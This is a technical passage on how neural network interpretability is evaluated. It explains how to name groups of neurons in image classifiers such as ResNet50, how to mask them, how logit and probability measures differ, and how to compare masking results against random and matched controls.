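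The runs also all reuse the same collection of images, although the argument treats each run as using a fresh sample. If nearly every photograph of petals in the collection also has a soft green blur behind them, a unit that responds to the blur may get the name "petals" in all 100 runs. Agreement between runs shows that the name is stable but does not establish that it is correct. Separating the two features requires photographs that contain only one of them, or edited copies with the petals removed.

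### From single units to groups

Most of these studies tested single units. Their methods also work for a group, as long as the researcher can combine its activations into one number per image. Cao and colleagues' geometric mean does this. For a group $G$ and an image or patch $v$, it is

$$M(v) = \left( \prod_{s \in G} \left| \frac{\phi_s(v)}{\max \phi_s} \right| \right)^{1/|G|}$$

where $\phi_s(v)$ is the activation of unit $s$, $\max \phi_s$ is its highest activation on any patch, and $|G|$ is the number of units. The score is high only if all the units are active.

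The geometric mean helps when a group contains polysemantic units. In the earlier example with three units, the petal group contains A, which responds only to petals, and B, which responds to petals and wings. On the wing patch W1, A is at 0 out of 10 and B is at 8 out of 8. On the petal patch P4, A is at 9 out of 10 and B is at 3 out of 8. An ordinary average gives 0.50 for the wing and 0.64 for the petal, which are hard to tell apart. The geometric mean gives 0 for the wing and 0.58 for the petal.

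The drawback is that one silent unit reduces the group's score to zero. Suppose each unit in a petal group is silent on 10% of photographs with petals, independently of the others. A group of five will score above zero on only 59% of those photographs, and a group of ten on 35%. Larger groups therefore miss more photographs with petals, even though every unit is a good detector. If the researcher counts the group of five as active when at least four of its units are, it will detect 92% of the photographs with petals, but it may also be active on more photographs without them.

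Dalal and colleagues measured this trade-off on real units. They found four that responded to skyscrapers and counted how often several were active at once:

| Units that must all be active | Skyscraper pictures | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

Requiring all four neurons to be active cut the false alarms by about three quarters but missed about a fifth of the skyscrapers. This supports the idea that a group can detect a concept better than its members can. However, the table includes only combinations that were active on more than 80% of pictures of their concept, so other groups may do worse.

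Cao and colleagues' remedy is to score only the five units closest to the group's centre. This biases the test in favour of the name, because the top patches of those units are the most typical of the group. They also divide each unit's activation by its maximum on patches of a single class. For the unit that reaches 12 on flamingos but never exceeds 1 on bee patches, an activation of 1 on a bee patch therefore counts as full strength. Dividing by the maximum over all classes would reduce it to 0.08.

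To test the name "petals" for a group, a researcher could score photographs from every class, leaving out those that NeurFlow used to form the group. People who cannot see the scores would label each photograph for "petals" and for rival names, both broader ("flower", "pink") and narrower ("rose petals"). The researcher would then compare how well each name's labels match the scores, using correlation, which needs no cut-off, and IoU at a stated cut-off. If the images are patches, the bootstrap should resample whole photographs with all their patches, because overlapping patches are not independent. Resampling only the test photographs measures uncertainty about the name. To measure uncertainty about which units belong together, the researcher would also have to resample the photographs used to form the group and rerun NeurFlow on each new sample.

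Even a name that passes may not describe what masking removes. On a photograph of a wing, the petal group scores zero, but masking the group removes B's response. In NeurFlow, masking also switches off any units beyond the five that the score includes. The researcher therefore also needs to test each masked unit separately and report which ones respond to something other than petals.

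## Masking a group and measuring the change in logit and probability

A group of neurons can detect petals perfectly and still have no effect on the "bee" logit, so researchers also mask the group and measure how the classifier's output changes. The size of the change depends on what replaces the activations and whether the researcher measures the logit or the probability. In the last block of ResNet50, the effect of masking can be calculated with simple arithmetic, so one of the usual checks provides weaker evidence than it appears to.

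### The procedure

For one photograph, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier normally, and save all the logits and the activations in the group's layer.
2. Replace the activations of every unit in the group, usually with zero, and leave the layer's other activations as they were.
3. Compute the later layers in order from the altered activations.
4. Record every logit again and subtract it from its original value.

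A channel in ResNet50's last stage has 49 values, one per position, and step 2 normally replaces all of them. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) also tried a narrower version that suppressed a feature only at the position where it was most active. Sharma ran both versions on the 50 image patches that activated each feature most. The average effect is likely to be larger on such patches than on a typical photograph, so researchers need to state which images they used.

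The effect of masking also depends on exactly where the researcher replaces a channel's values. Each block of ResNet50 adds its result to its own input through a shortcut, so if a researcher masks a channel before this addition, the input's value for that channel remains. Masking the block's output removes both the result and the input's value. Cao and colleagues masked groups in "layer4.2", the name of ResNet50's last block in the software library PyTorch.

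### What to put in place of the activations

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value, even though setting a unit to zero seems the obvious way to switch it off. In ResNet50, a zero usually means that a channel's pattern is absent, but it can also mean that something else suppressed the channel. Hesse and colleagues found significant suppression of this kind in 2,036 of the 2,048 channels in the network's last stage.

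*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a unit's activation can damage the network's performance. *Deletion* removes information the unit carried about the image. *Spoofing* adds false information, which can make the network treat the image as a different one or produce combinations of activations that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the network relied on the unit.

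Suppose a unit in a middle layer computes max(0, red − petals) and raises the "ladybug" logit, because red things without petals are often ladybugs. On a photograph of a bee on a red flower, "red" is 6 and "petals" is 5, so the unit outputs 1. If a researcher sets the petal group to zero, the unit's output rises to 6. The probability of "bee" then falls partly because the unit has wrongly raised the "ladybug" logit.

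Similar problems occur when researchers remove parts of a photograph. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), blacking out square patches shifted ResNet50's predictions towards unrelated classes such as "crossword" and "jigsaw puzzle".

The most common alternatives to zero are the unit's average activation over a collection of images (*mean ablation*) and its activation on another image chosen at random (*resampling*). The average depends on the collection. Suppose a group's activation is 3 on one photograph of a bee, 2 on average over photographs of bees, and 0.3 on average over all classes, and each point of activation adds one point to the "bee" logit. Masking lowers the logit by 3 with zero, by 2.7 with the average over all classes, and by 1 with the average over bees. The last figure leaves out the 2 points that the group adds, on average, to the logit for a photograph of a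 bee.

Li and Janson propose choosing the constant that does the least damage:

$$r^* = \arg\min_r \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; r),\ M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the network's normal output on image $x$, $M(x; r)$ is its output when the group's activations are set to $r$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. The search starts from the mean and adjusts $r$ in small steps. No replacement that doesn't depend on the image does less damage on average than the best constant $r$. This includes random replacements, because their average damage is an average over the constants they might take, and each of those constants does at least as much damage as the best one.

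One comparison of the methods used GPT-2-small, an early language model, on a task where it completes a sentence with the right name. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as resampling it and 33.0% as much as using its mean. Most of the damage from zeroing therefore came from the inserted value rather than the lost information. The gap may be smaller in ResNet50, where zero is an ordinary value for a channel.

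Li and Janson acknowledge that the best constant may bring out mechanisms that the network does not normally use for the task. A constant fitted only to photographs of bees will also preserve whatever those photographs have in common. For example, if a petal group is at 3 on nearly all of them, the best constant will be about 3, and masking will seem to have no effect even if the group adds three points to every "bee" logit. A researcher who wants to know whether the classifier uses the group for "bee" should fit the constant to images from all classes.

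The choice of replacement value can change the conclusion. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a test on transformers that kept only the components thought to produce a prediction and replaced all the others. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the others were set to zero and in 3% when they were resampled. Much of what a model computes lowers the score of the predicted word. Zeroing removes this effect too, so the prediction survived more often for a reason unrelated to the components that were kept.

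Resampling also tends to change activations more than substituting the mean does. If a unit's activations on different images are independent, the typical gap between two of them is $\sqrt{2}$ times the typical gap between one of them and the mean. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, use this to explain a result from MambaVision-T, an image classifier with 12 blocks of the kind they studied. Resampling reduced accuracy significantly more than substituting the mean did for seven of the blocks, and significantly less for none of them.

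No replacement value is best in every network. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports steadier results with zero than with the mean. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), the main finding held with zero, the mean and activations from a contrasting input. A researcher can run a smaller version of this comparison by masking a group once with zero and once with the mean over all classes. If the results differ, they may depend more on the replacement value than on the group.

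### Logit or probability

Suppose there are only three classes, "bee", "fly" and "ant", with logits of 5, 3 and 2. The table shows how different changes to the logits affect four measures. The *margin* is the "bee" logit minus the highest competing logit, and the *log-odds* is the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "bee".

| Logits (bee, fly, ant) | Drop in "bee" logit | Probability of "bee" | Margin | Log-odds |
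|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2 (original) | – | 0.84 | 2 | 1.69 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 2 | 1.69 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 15, 3, 2 (original) | – | 0.99999 | 12 | 11.69 |
| 11, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.9995 | 8 | 7.69 |

If all three logits fall by 1, no probability changes, but a researcher who recorded only the "bee" logit would see an effect. The researcher would also miss the fall in the probability of "bee" when the "fly" logit rises to 5 and the "bee" logit stays the same.

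Two classifiers can give the same probabilities on every photograph but have different logit drops. Suppose someone adds 0.5 to the weight from one channel to every class. All the logits rise by the same amount, so the probabilities do not change. But masking that channel now lowers the "bee" logit by an extra 0.5 for each point of activation. Researchers can remove this arbitrary part by subtracting the average drop over all classes. If masking lowers the "bee" logit by 3 and the average logit by 0.4, the adjusted drop is 2.6.

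Probability has the opposite weakness of hiding large logit changes when the classifier is confident. If the logits are 15, 3 and 2, lowering the first by 4 barely changes the probability of its class. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999%, which takes a logit increase of 9.22. In the middle of the probability range, a small change in the logit can change the probability a lot.

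The log-odds avoids both problems:

$$\log \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c} = z_c - \log \sum_{j \neq c} e^{z_j}$$

The log-odds of a class compare its logit with those of all the other classes, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them. Unlike the probability, they have no upper limit. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a switch to log-odds after several crops of a photograph reached probabilities too close to 100% to compare.

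The raw logit is still useful because it is a sum of contributions, which makes them easy to trace. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports both measures for language models, using logits to see what each component adds and probabilities to separate changes in one answer from changes shared by all. The choice of measure can affect which components seem important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the last token of a sentence's subject stood out much more under probability than under the difference between two logits.

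These numbers don't directly measure how often the prediction changes, because the effect of a drop depends on how far the class leads the others. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports both the average logit drop and the share of predictions that changed. Removing the most influential concept lowered the logit by only 0.03 on average but changed 5.9% of predictions. Removing the top ten lowered it by 0.23, over seven times as much, and changed 16.9% of predictions, less than three times as many.

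Average probability and accuracy can move in opposite directions. When Kousar and Zia masked one block of MambaVision-T, the average probability of the correct class rose but accuracy fell. They therefore also recorded the correct class's rank among the 1,000 logits, which stays the same if only the classifier's confidence changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends continuous measures such as the logit difference for exploring a network, and accepts all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy for confirming a finding.

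### The last block of ResNet50

After ResNet50's last block, the network only averages each channel and applies one linear layer. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) used this structure to map which parts of a photograph support a class. The same structure also gives an exact formula for the effect of masking.

The logit is $z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\, a_k$, where $a_k$ is the average activation of channel $k$. Setting every channel in group $G$ to zero removes their terms from this sum and leaves the others as they were, because no later layer combines them. The logit drop is therefore

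$$D_c(G) = \sum_{k \in G} w_{c,k}\, a_k$$

Suppose a group has three channels with weights to "bee" of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, and average activations of 4, 5 and 2. Masking the group lowers the "bee" logit by 2.0 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. The researcher can calculate this drop from the first run, without masking anything. The same formula gives the drop for every other class, and the researcher can then compute the new probabilities from the reduced logits.

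Replacing each channel's average with a constant $r_k$ instead of zero gives

$$D_c(G) = \sum_{k \in G} w_{c,k}\, a_k - \sum_{k \in G} w_{c,k}\, r_k$$

The second sum is the same for every photograph, so masking with zero, the mean or an optimised constant gives different drops but ranks the photographs in the same order. Matching rankings would be reassuring in an earlier layer, where they could differ, but they are guaranteed here.

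GoogLeNet ends this way, but not every classifier does. VGG-16 has three linear layers, with negative values set to zero between them, and ConvNeXt rescales the averages before its linear layer. For these two networks, the formula is at best an approximation.

### Top logit-drop images

Cao and colleagues use the term *top logit-drop images* for the images on which masking a group lowers the class logit most. They select these from both the validation photographs of the class and the patches that NeurFlow cut from photographs of the class. If the selected images show the same feature as the gallery, Cao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the group represents that feature.

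In the last block, the formula shows that the images with the largest logit drops are those with the largest weighted sum of the group's activations. For a single unit with a positive weight, ranking patches by logit drop gives the same order as ranking them by average activation. If the gallery uses that average and the same patches, the two sets of images are identical whatever the unit responds to, even if a person could not name it.

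The match is not exact for a group, because its units can have different weights. In the earlier three-unit example, the petal group contained A, which responds only to petals, and B, which responds to petals and wings. The table gives the drop for two sets of weights, with the activations of A and B taken as averages in the last block.

| Patch | Unit A | Unit B | Drop with weights 0.3 and 0.3 | Drop with weights 0.1 and 0.5 |
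|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (petals) | 9 | 8 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| P2 (petals) | 8 | 7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| P3 (petals) | 10 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| P4 (petals) | 9 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| W1 (wing) | 0 | 8 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| W2 (wing) | 0 | 7 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| W3 (wing) | 0 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| W4 (wing) | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

With equal weights, the four largest drops are all on petals. With weights of 0.1 and 0.5, two of the four largest are on wings, because most of the group's effect on "bee" goes through B. So the check can fail, and a failure shows that the images on which the group most affects the logit are not the ones in the gallery. But a pass mostly shows that the units with large weights are active on the gallery's images.

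The check does not help determine which visible feature the group responds to. The invented group that responds to the soft green blur behind flowers would pass easily, because the photographs with the most blur are close-ups of flowers, so its exemplary images and its top logit-drop images would all show petals. Cao and colleagues reason that if a group represents petals and raises the "bee" logit, masking it should lower the logit most on images with petals, but the same result can occur when the group represents something else.

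This also affects their comparison with NeuCEPT, which selects units by how much information they carry about the logit. For three classes, Cao and colleagues took 16 units from the last block with each method, grouped them the same way, and masked the two groups that scored highest on a misclassified image. For "bald eagle" and "great white shark", they report that the images with the largest logit drops looked more like the gallery for NeurFlow than for NeuCEPT. Masking NeurFlow's groups also changed the probabilities substantially, while masking NeuCEPT's had no effect.

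The formula suggests why masking NeurFlow's groups has a larger effect than masking NeuCEPT's. NeurFlow picks units with large weighted activations, so masking them is likely to produce large drops. NeuCEPT can pick a unit with a small weight, or one whose small changes in activation are informative. The comparison supports the claim that NeurFlow finds units with more influence on the logit, but it is weak evidence that NeurFlow's galleries describe the units better. Because Cao and colleagues compared probabilities, they may also have missed small drops in the logit from masking NeuCEPT's groups when the prediction was confident.

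### The importance score measures the same drop

There is a further overlap between choosing the units and masking them. NeurFlow's importance score uses integrated gradients to estimate the effect of setting a unit to zero. With an exact integral in place of its 50 steps, the two would be equal. Let $f(t)$ be the logit when the unit's activation is $t$ and everything else in its layer stays fixed. If the actual activation is $x$, then

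$$x \int_0^1 f'(\alpha x)\, d\alpha = f(x) - f(0)$$

The left side is the integrated-gradients score with a zero baseline, and the right side is the logit drop from setting the unit to zero. They are equal because adding up a function's slope along an interval gives its total change (the fundamental theorem of calculus).

The equality holds for each unit when the units are scaled one at a time, as in the version of the score that Arora and colleagues give. When researchers scale all of a layer's units together, only the total of their scores has to match. For example, if $y = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ and both units are at 3, then $y$ is 3. Setting either unit to zero lowers $y$ by 3, and scaling that unit alone gives it a score of 3. Scaling both together gives each a score of 1.5, because $y$ starts to rise only halfway along the path.

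The baseline for the score also has to match the replacement value, so a researcher who masks with the mean should use the mean as the baseline instead of zero. In some experiments, Arora and colleagues scored units against a zero baseline but tested the chosen units with mean ablation, so their test did not just repeat the selection.

In ResNet50's last block, the score is exact even with 50 steps, so masking largely repeats what the score already measures. For any group of the 16 units that NeurFlow selects for "bee", the sum of their scores equals the total logit drop that masking them causes on the 50 patches with the highest "bee" logits. A large drop on those patches only confirms that NeurFlow selected units with large contributions. Masking adds new evidence when the researcher applies it to other images, such as photographs that the classifier mislabelled.

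### Earlier layers

When the masked group is in an earlier layer, later computations can strengthen, weaken or cancel the effect of masking, so the drop in the logit is no longer a simple weighted sum. Suppose a later unit computes $\max(0,\ \text{petals} + \text{stripes} - 6)$ and feeds the "bee" logit with a weight of 1. A photograph of a meadow has "petals" at 9 and "stripes" at 0, so the unit outputs 3. A photograph of a bee on a small flower has "petals" at 5 and "stripes" at 6, so the unit outputs 5. Masking the petal group reduces the unit's output to 0 in both cases, so the logit falls by 3 for the meadow and by 5 for the bee, although the petal group was more active on the meadow.

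The images with the largest logit drops can therefore differ from the most activating images, so it is more informative when the two sets look alike. Cao and colleagues say that they chose the last block because it has few groups and that their results were consistent across several layers. The results from earlier layers would be stronger evidence than the images they print from the last block.

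Some of the resemblance remains automatic at any depth. If a group is already at zero on an image, setting it to zero changes nothing, so every image with a logit drop must activate the group at least a little. A researcher can reduce this effect by comparing images on which the group is about equally active. If the logit falls further on images with petals than on those without, the drop gives information that the activations did not. Masking with the mean instead of zero also affects images on which the group is inactive, because it raises the group's activation from zero to the mean.

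The logit drops from masking units or groups separately may not add up to the drop from masking them together. Suppose two groups respond to petals and later layers cap their joint contribution at 4 points. If each group supplies 4 points on its own, masking either one has no effect, but masking both lowers the logit by 4. A researcher who tested the groups separately would wrongly conclude that the classifier does not use petals.

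Kousar and Zia found a similar pattern in whole blocks. Masking all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T lowered its accuracy by 20.6 percentage points, almost seven times the sum of the losses from masking each one alone. Language models also have components that take over when others are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for these backups by masking components again after others have been masked. Its ranking of the backups stayed stable under four kinds of replacement.

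Masking neurons in earlier layers is therefore a more demanding test, but the result is harder to interpret. The replacement value can change the ranking of images as well as the size of the drops, and false signals can spread through more layers. A large drop may also reflect the network's sensitivity to any disturbance at that point. Researchers can check this only by masking or disturbing other units by a comparable amount.

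## Comparing the masking result with controls

If masking a petal group lowers the "bee" logit by 3 points, the researcher still has to find out whether masking other units would have lowered it as much. This requires a control, which is another set of units or photographs put through the same procedure. The usual control is a random set of units, but masking almost any influential group will have a larger effect than masking a random set.

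### Overall accuracy or the accuracy of one class

An early dispute about masking turned on what to measure. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than other units. They gave each unit a selectivity score:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

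Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on bees and 2 on everything else scores 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues then masked the units one at a time and measured how much the loss rose over the whole test set. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In a classifier of small photographs, it was −0.428, so masking the more selective units tended to do less damage, mainly in the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, masking selective channels did no more damage than masking the others. They warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

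In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ran similar tests but recorded accuracy for each class separately. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Masking it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". Masking a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. These losses barely change overall accuracy because it is an average over all 365 classes, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points.

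The two sets of results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that masking more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. The relevant measure for a claim about "bee" is how much masking changes accuracy on the "bee" class.

Picking the class that loses the most accuracy exaggerates the effect of masking, because some of the 365 classes will lose accuracy by chance. The dataset has 200 test photographs per class. If masking a unit changed whether the classifier was right on 5% of photographs, with gains and losses equally likely, the largest drop in any class would typically be about 5 percentage points. Chance cannot explain losses of 23 or 50 points, and the largest losses would be unlikely to fall by chance on the classes in which beds or waterfalls matter.

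Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes and note that their results may not apply to units selective for features. A petal group could respond only to petals and still have low class selectivity, because petals appear in photographs of daisies, bees and butterflies.

### Comparisons with random units

Zhou and colleagues also masked groups of units, building each group by repeatedly adding the unit that lowered a given class's accuracy most. Averaged over all classes, masking 5 of these units lowered accuracy by about 28 points, and masking 10 lowered it by more than 40. Masking random units made almost no difference.

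Part of this gap comes from how the units were selected. Zhou and colleagues chose the units by their effect on validation accuracy and then reported accuracy on the same photographs, so units that mattered there by chance looked more important than they were. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) avoids this by ranking units on training images and measuring the effect on validation images. In its scene classifier, the four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Keeping the 20 most important units and masking the other 492 in the layer lowered the accuracy for ski resorts by only 3.7%, to 77.7%.

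Cao and colleagues ran tests on 50 random classes, using 4, 8 or 16 core concept neurons for each target unit. They masked either those neurons or all the others, in one layer or several, and repeated the tests with equal numbers of random units. Masking the core concept neurons always lowered accuracy more than masking random units. The gap was widest at layer 5a of GoogLeNet, where masking the core concept neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero, while masking random units barely changed it. Keeping only the core concept neurons also preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random units, although the results were less stable with fewer neurons per target.

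To check whether 16 neurons per target were enough, Cao and colleagues added 50% more, choosing those that NeuronMCT ranked highest. This made almost no difference in ResNet50. In GoogLeNet, it improved performance by 25% at one layer when they kept only the chosen neurons.

These tests support NeurFlow's choice of neurons, but they do not test any single group, because Cao and colleagues masked or kept all of a class's core concept neurons together. They also selected the neurons and measured accuracy using photographs from the same validation set.

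Kwon and colleagues tested their Granular Concept Circuits on 100 photographs. They masked the units in the circuits for each photograph, then an equal number of units outside the circuits, then an equal number drawn at random. The table shows how far the average logit fell:

| Classifier | Inside the circuits | Outside the circuits | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 10.76 | 1.05 | 1.51 |
| ResNet101 | 11.28 | 2.88 | 3.66 |
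| VGG19 | 8.01 | 1.01 | 1.91 |
| MobileNetV3 | 4.39 | 1.46 | 2.33 |
| Average | 8.61 | 1.60 | 2.35 |

These figures come from the logits that Kwon and colleagues list for each classifier. Their text gives slightly different averages of 8.67 for units inside the circuits and 1.74 for units outside. Masking random units did more damage than masking units outside the circuits, probably because a random draw can include some circuit units.

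The controls match the circuits in number of units but not in how active those units are. Each circuit starts from a unit that is unusually active on the photograph, while many of the randomly chosen control units will already be at or near zero, so masking them changes little.

### Why random units are a weak control

NeurFlow selects units for their importance, so masking them should lower the logit more than masking random units does, whatever the selected units respond to. In ResNet50's last block, the logit is a sum of one term per channel, and 16 random channels out of 2,048 supply 0.8% of that sum on average. If the sum is 15, masking them lowers the logit by about 0.12. Masking the 16 channels with the largest terms will lower it by much more, even if no one can say what those channels have in common.

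If someone swapped the names of a petal group and a stripe group, every number in the comparison with random units would stay the same. So if masking the petal group has a larger effect than masking random units, that is evidence that the classifier uses the group, but not that the group stands for petals.

A random control is even weaker if random sets have almost no chance of success. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested explanations of a model of fruit fly motion vision, using 50 trained versions of the model. It kept only the 32 cell types in the known anatomical pathways for motion and counted how many of eight kinds of motion-detecting cell still had roughly their normal tuning. For comparison, it also tested 20 random sets of 32 types in each version. These sets kept the same 21 essential types, including the motion-detecting cells, and differed only in the other 11.

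The anatomical set scored higher than all 20 random sets in 35 of the 50 versions, but it reached the target of six working kinds of cell in only 4. A score of 1 was usually enough to beat the random sets, because 989 of the 1,000 random sets scored zero. Researchers who keep a few units and mask the rest therefore need to report how well the network still works, as well as whether the kept units beat a random set.

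Masking a random set of neurons can also do a lot of damage. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared the neurons assigned to each of 16 constructs with 320 random sets of the same size. A few random sets included neurons that the model depends on heavily, which gave the distribution of damage a long tail. At the end of training, masking the assigned neurons did more damage than masking any of the random sets for only 8 of the 16 constructs. Researchers should therefore report the full range of random results, because an average would not show these cases.

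### Controls that match the group

A better control is a group that is just as important but has a different name. For the petal group, this could be a wing group in the same layer, with the same number of units, a similar total importance score for "bee", and no units in common. NeurFlow can put a polysemantic unit in both groups, so the researcher may have to leave out shared units or mask them separately.

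In language models, a random control and a matched control gave different results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* identified the components that five models used for each of six tasks, such as addition, and tested them on new examples. For most tasks, masking these components lowered accuracy more than masking an equal number of random components of the same type. But masking the components for a different task lowered accuracy almost as much, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points. The sets for different tasks overlapped heavily, so the models probably need many of these components for almost any task. When the paper used individual neurons instead of larger components, the difference rose to 29.4 points.

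Researchers can also match the amount of activation they remove. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds each control by adding random features until masking them removes about as much activation as masking the tested set. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each tested feature with five others that activate about as strongly on the same inputs. Masking those five had almost no effect on the measured outputs, so a control matched only on activation can be nearly as weak a comparison as a random one.

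*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) adds two comparisons for neurons in language models. The first masks the neurons with the largest weights, to test whether large weights alone explain the damage. The second masks more and more random neurons until the damage matches that from masking the chosen ones. In one model, this took almost 10% of all neurons.

In ResNet50's last block, where the importance score equals the logit drop, two groups with the same total score for "bee" lower the logit by the same average amount on the patches used for scoring. The comparison therefore has to show *where* each group matters. Three kinds of photographs help:

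- *Photographs of bees without petals.* If the petal group stands for petals, masking it should lower the "bee" logit much less on these than on photographs of bees with petals. The wing group should not show the same difference.
- *Photographs of other classes.* Masking the petal group may well affect "daisy", but it should have little effect on "truck". A large effect on "truck" would suggest that the classifier uses these units for something more general.
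- *Photographs that played no part in forming the group.* They show whether the effect holds beyond the images that NeurFlow used to choose the units.

Running the comparison in both directions helps rule out other explanations. Medical Xpress (2022) describes an experiment on VGG-16 in which researchers masked each filter in the last convolutional layer and measured the loss on faces and on objects separately. If masking the "face" filters mainly harms face recognition and masking the "object" filters mainly harms object recognition, neither result can be due to one set of filters being more important for both tasks, or to one task being easier to disrupt.

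Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, combined several of these controls in a test of how GPT-2 small completes a repeated sequence of four words. Huang used half of the examples to choose the five most important attention heads (components that move information between words) and the other half to test them. Masking the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average. Masking random sets of five heads lowered it by 0.029, and masking random sets from the same layers as the chosen heads lowered it by 0.051. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen heads.

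There was weaker evidence that the heads mattered specifically for this task. Huang subtracted the effect on arithmetic problems from the effect on word sequences, which left 0.139. About 8% of random sets gave a difference at least that large. In a larger repeat, the difference fell to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets reached it. The heads clearly influenced the output, but there was no reliable evidence that they were specialised for copying.

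### An example that passes one control and fails another

In this invented example, a researcher masks a petal group of five units in a middle layer of ResNet50. The test uses 40 new photographs of each kind, and the table shows the average drop in the logit of the correct class.

| Masked units | Bees with petals | Bees without petals | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petal group | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
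| Five random units, average of 1,000 draws | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Five random units, largest of 1,000 draws | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Wing group of similar importance | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

The petal group easily passes the random control. On photographs of bees with petals, masking the group lowers the logit by 3.0, more than masking any of the 1,000 random sets does. On its own, this result would look like strong evidence that the group stands for petals.

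Petals make little difference to the effect of masking the group. The drop is 0.2 points larger on photographs with petals than on those without, and for the wing group the difference is 0.1 points. If the drops on individual photographs typically vary by about 1 point, the standard error of the difference between two sets of 40 is about 0.22, so neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

Masking the petal group also lowers the "truck" logit by 2.5, so these units seem to support many classes. The classifier uses them to predict "bee", but these results are not evidence that they stand for petals. Logit drops of 3.0 for bees with petals, 0.6 for bees without them and 0.1 for trucks would have fitted the name much better.

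Even that result would not rule out that the group responds to the green blur behind the flowers instead.

### When masking has little effect

A group may be in use even if masking it causes only a small drop, because other units may carry the same information. Morcos and colleagues explain how this can happen with *dropout*, a training method that switches off a random share of the units at each step. A network can withstand this by storing copies of the same information in several units. Removing any one copy then has little effect, but the network fails if all of them are removed together.

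Their experiments fit this explanation. They used dropout to train networks on handwritten digits with random labels, which the networks could only memorise. Masking units had little effect until the masked share exceeded the share that dropout had switched off in training, and then accuracy fell steeply.

To look for copies of the petal group, a researcher can find units whose activations rise and fall with the group's and mask both sets together. If this lowers the "bee" logit by far more than the sum of the drops from masking each set alone, each set can probably make up for the loss of the other. The researcher should also mask the petal group together with as many random units as there are in the second set, because masking more units usually does more damage, whichever units they are.

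When a group of units in ResNet50's last block is masked, other units that carry the same information cannot prevent a logit drop, because no later layer can compensate for the terms that masking removes. The logit can still stay the same if the effects of the masked units cancel, for example when one unit adds 2 points and another subtracts 2.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that reliance on masking single units could explain why studies of selective units reached conflicting results. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that masking can show only how a network behaves without a unit it was trained with. Researchers have also trained networks with a penalty on selectivity to test whether networks need selective units at all. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity matters for learning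 early in training. A unit that seems unnecessary in the finished classifier may therefore have helped the network learn.

Masking the finished network is the right way to test whether a particular classifier uses petals, but another classifier with the same design may give a different result. When Dhawan silenced the main motion-detecting cells in 50 versions of the fly model, 40 versions reproduced the original behaviour on at most two of eight test clips, while two did so on six.

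A null result can also come from the measurement. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic problems right, so masking could not lower its accuracy. On the word sequences it was right 99.5% of the time, and its confidence could fall a lot without changing its answers. The log-probability of the right answer showed changes in both cases.

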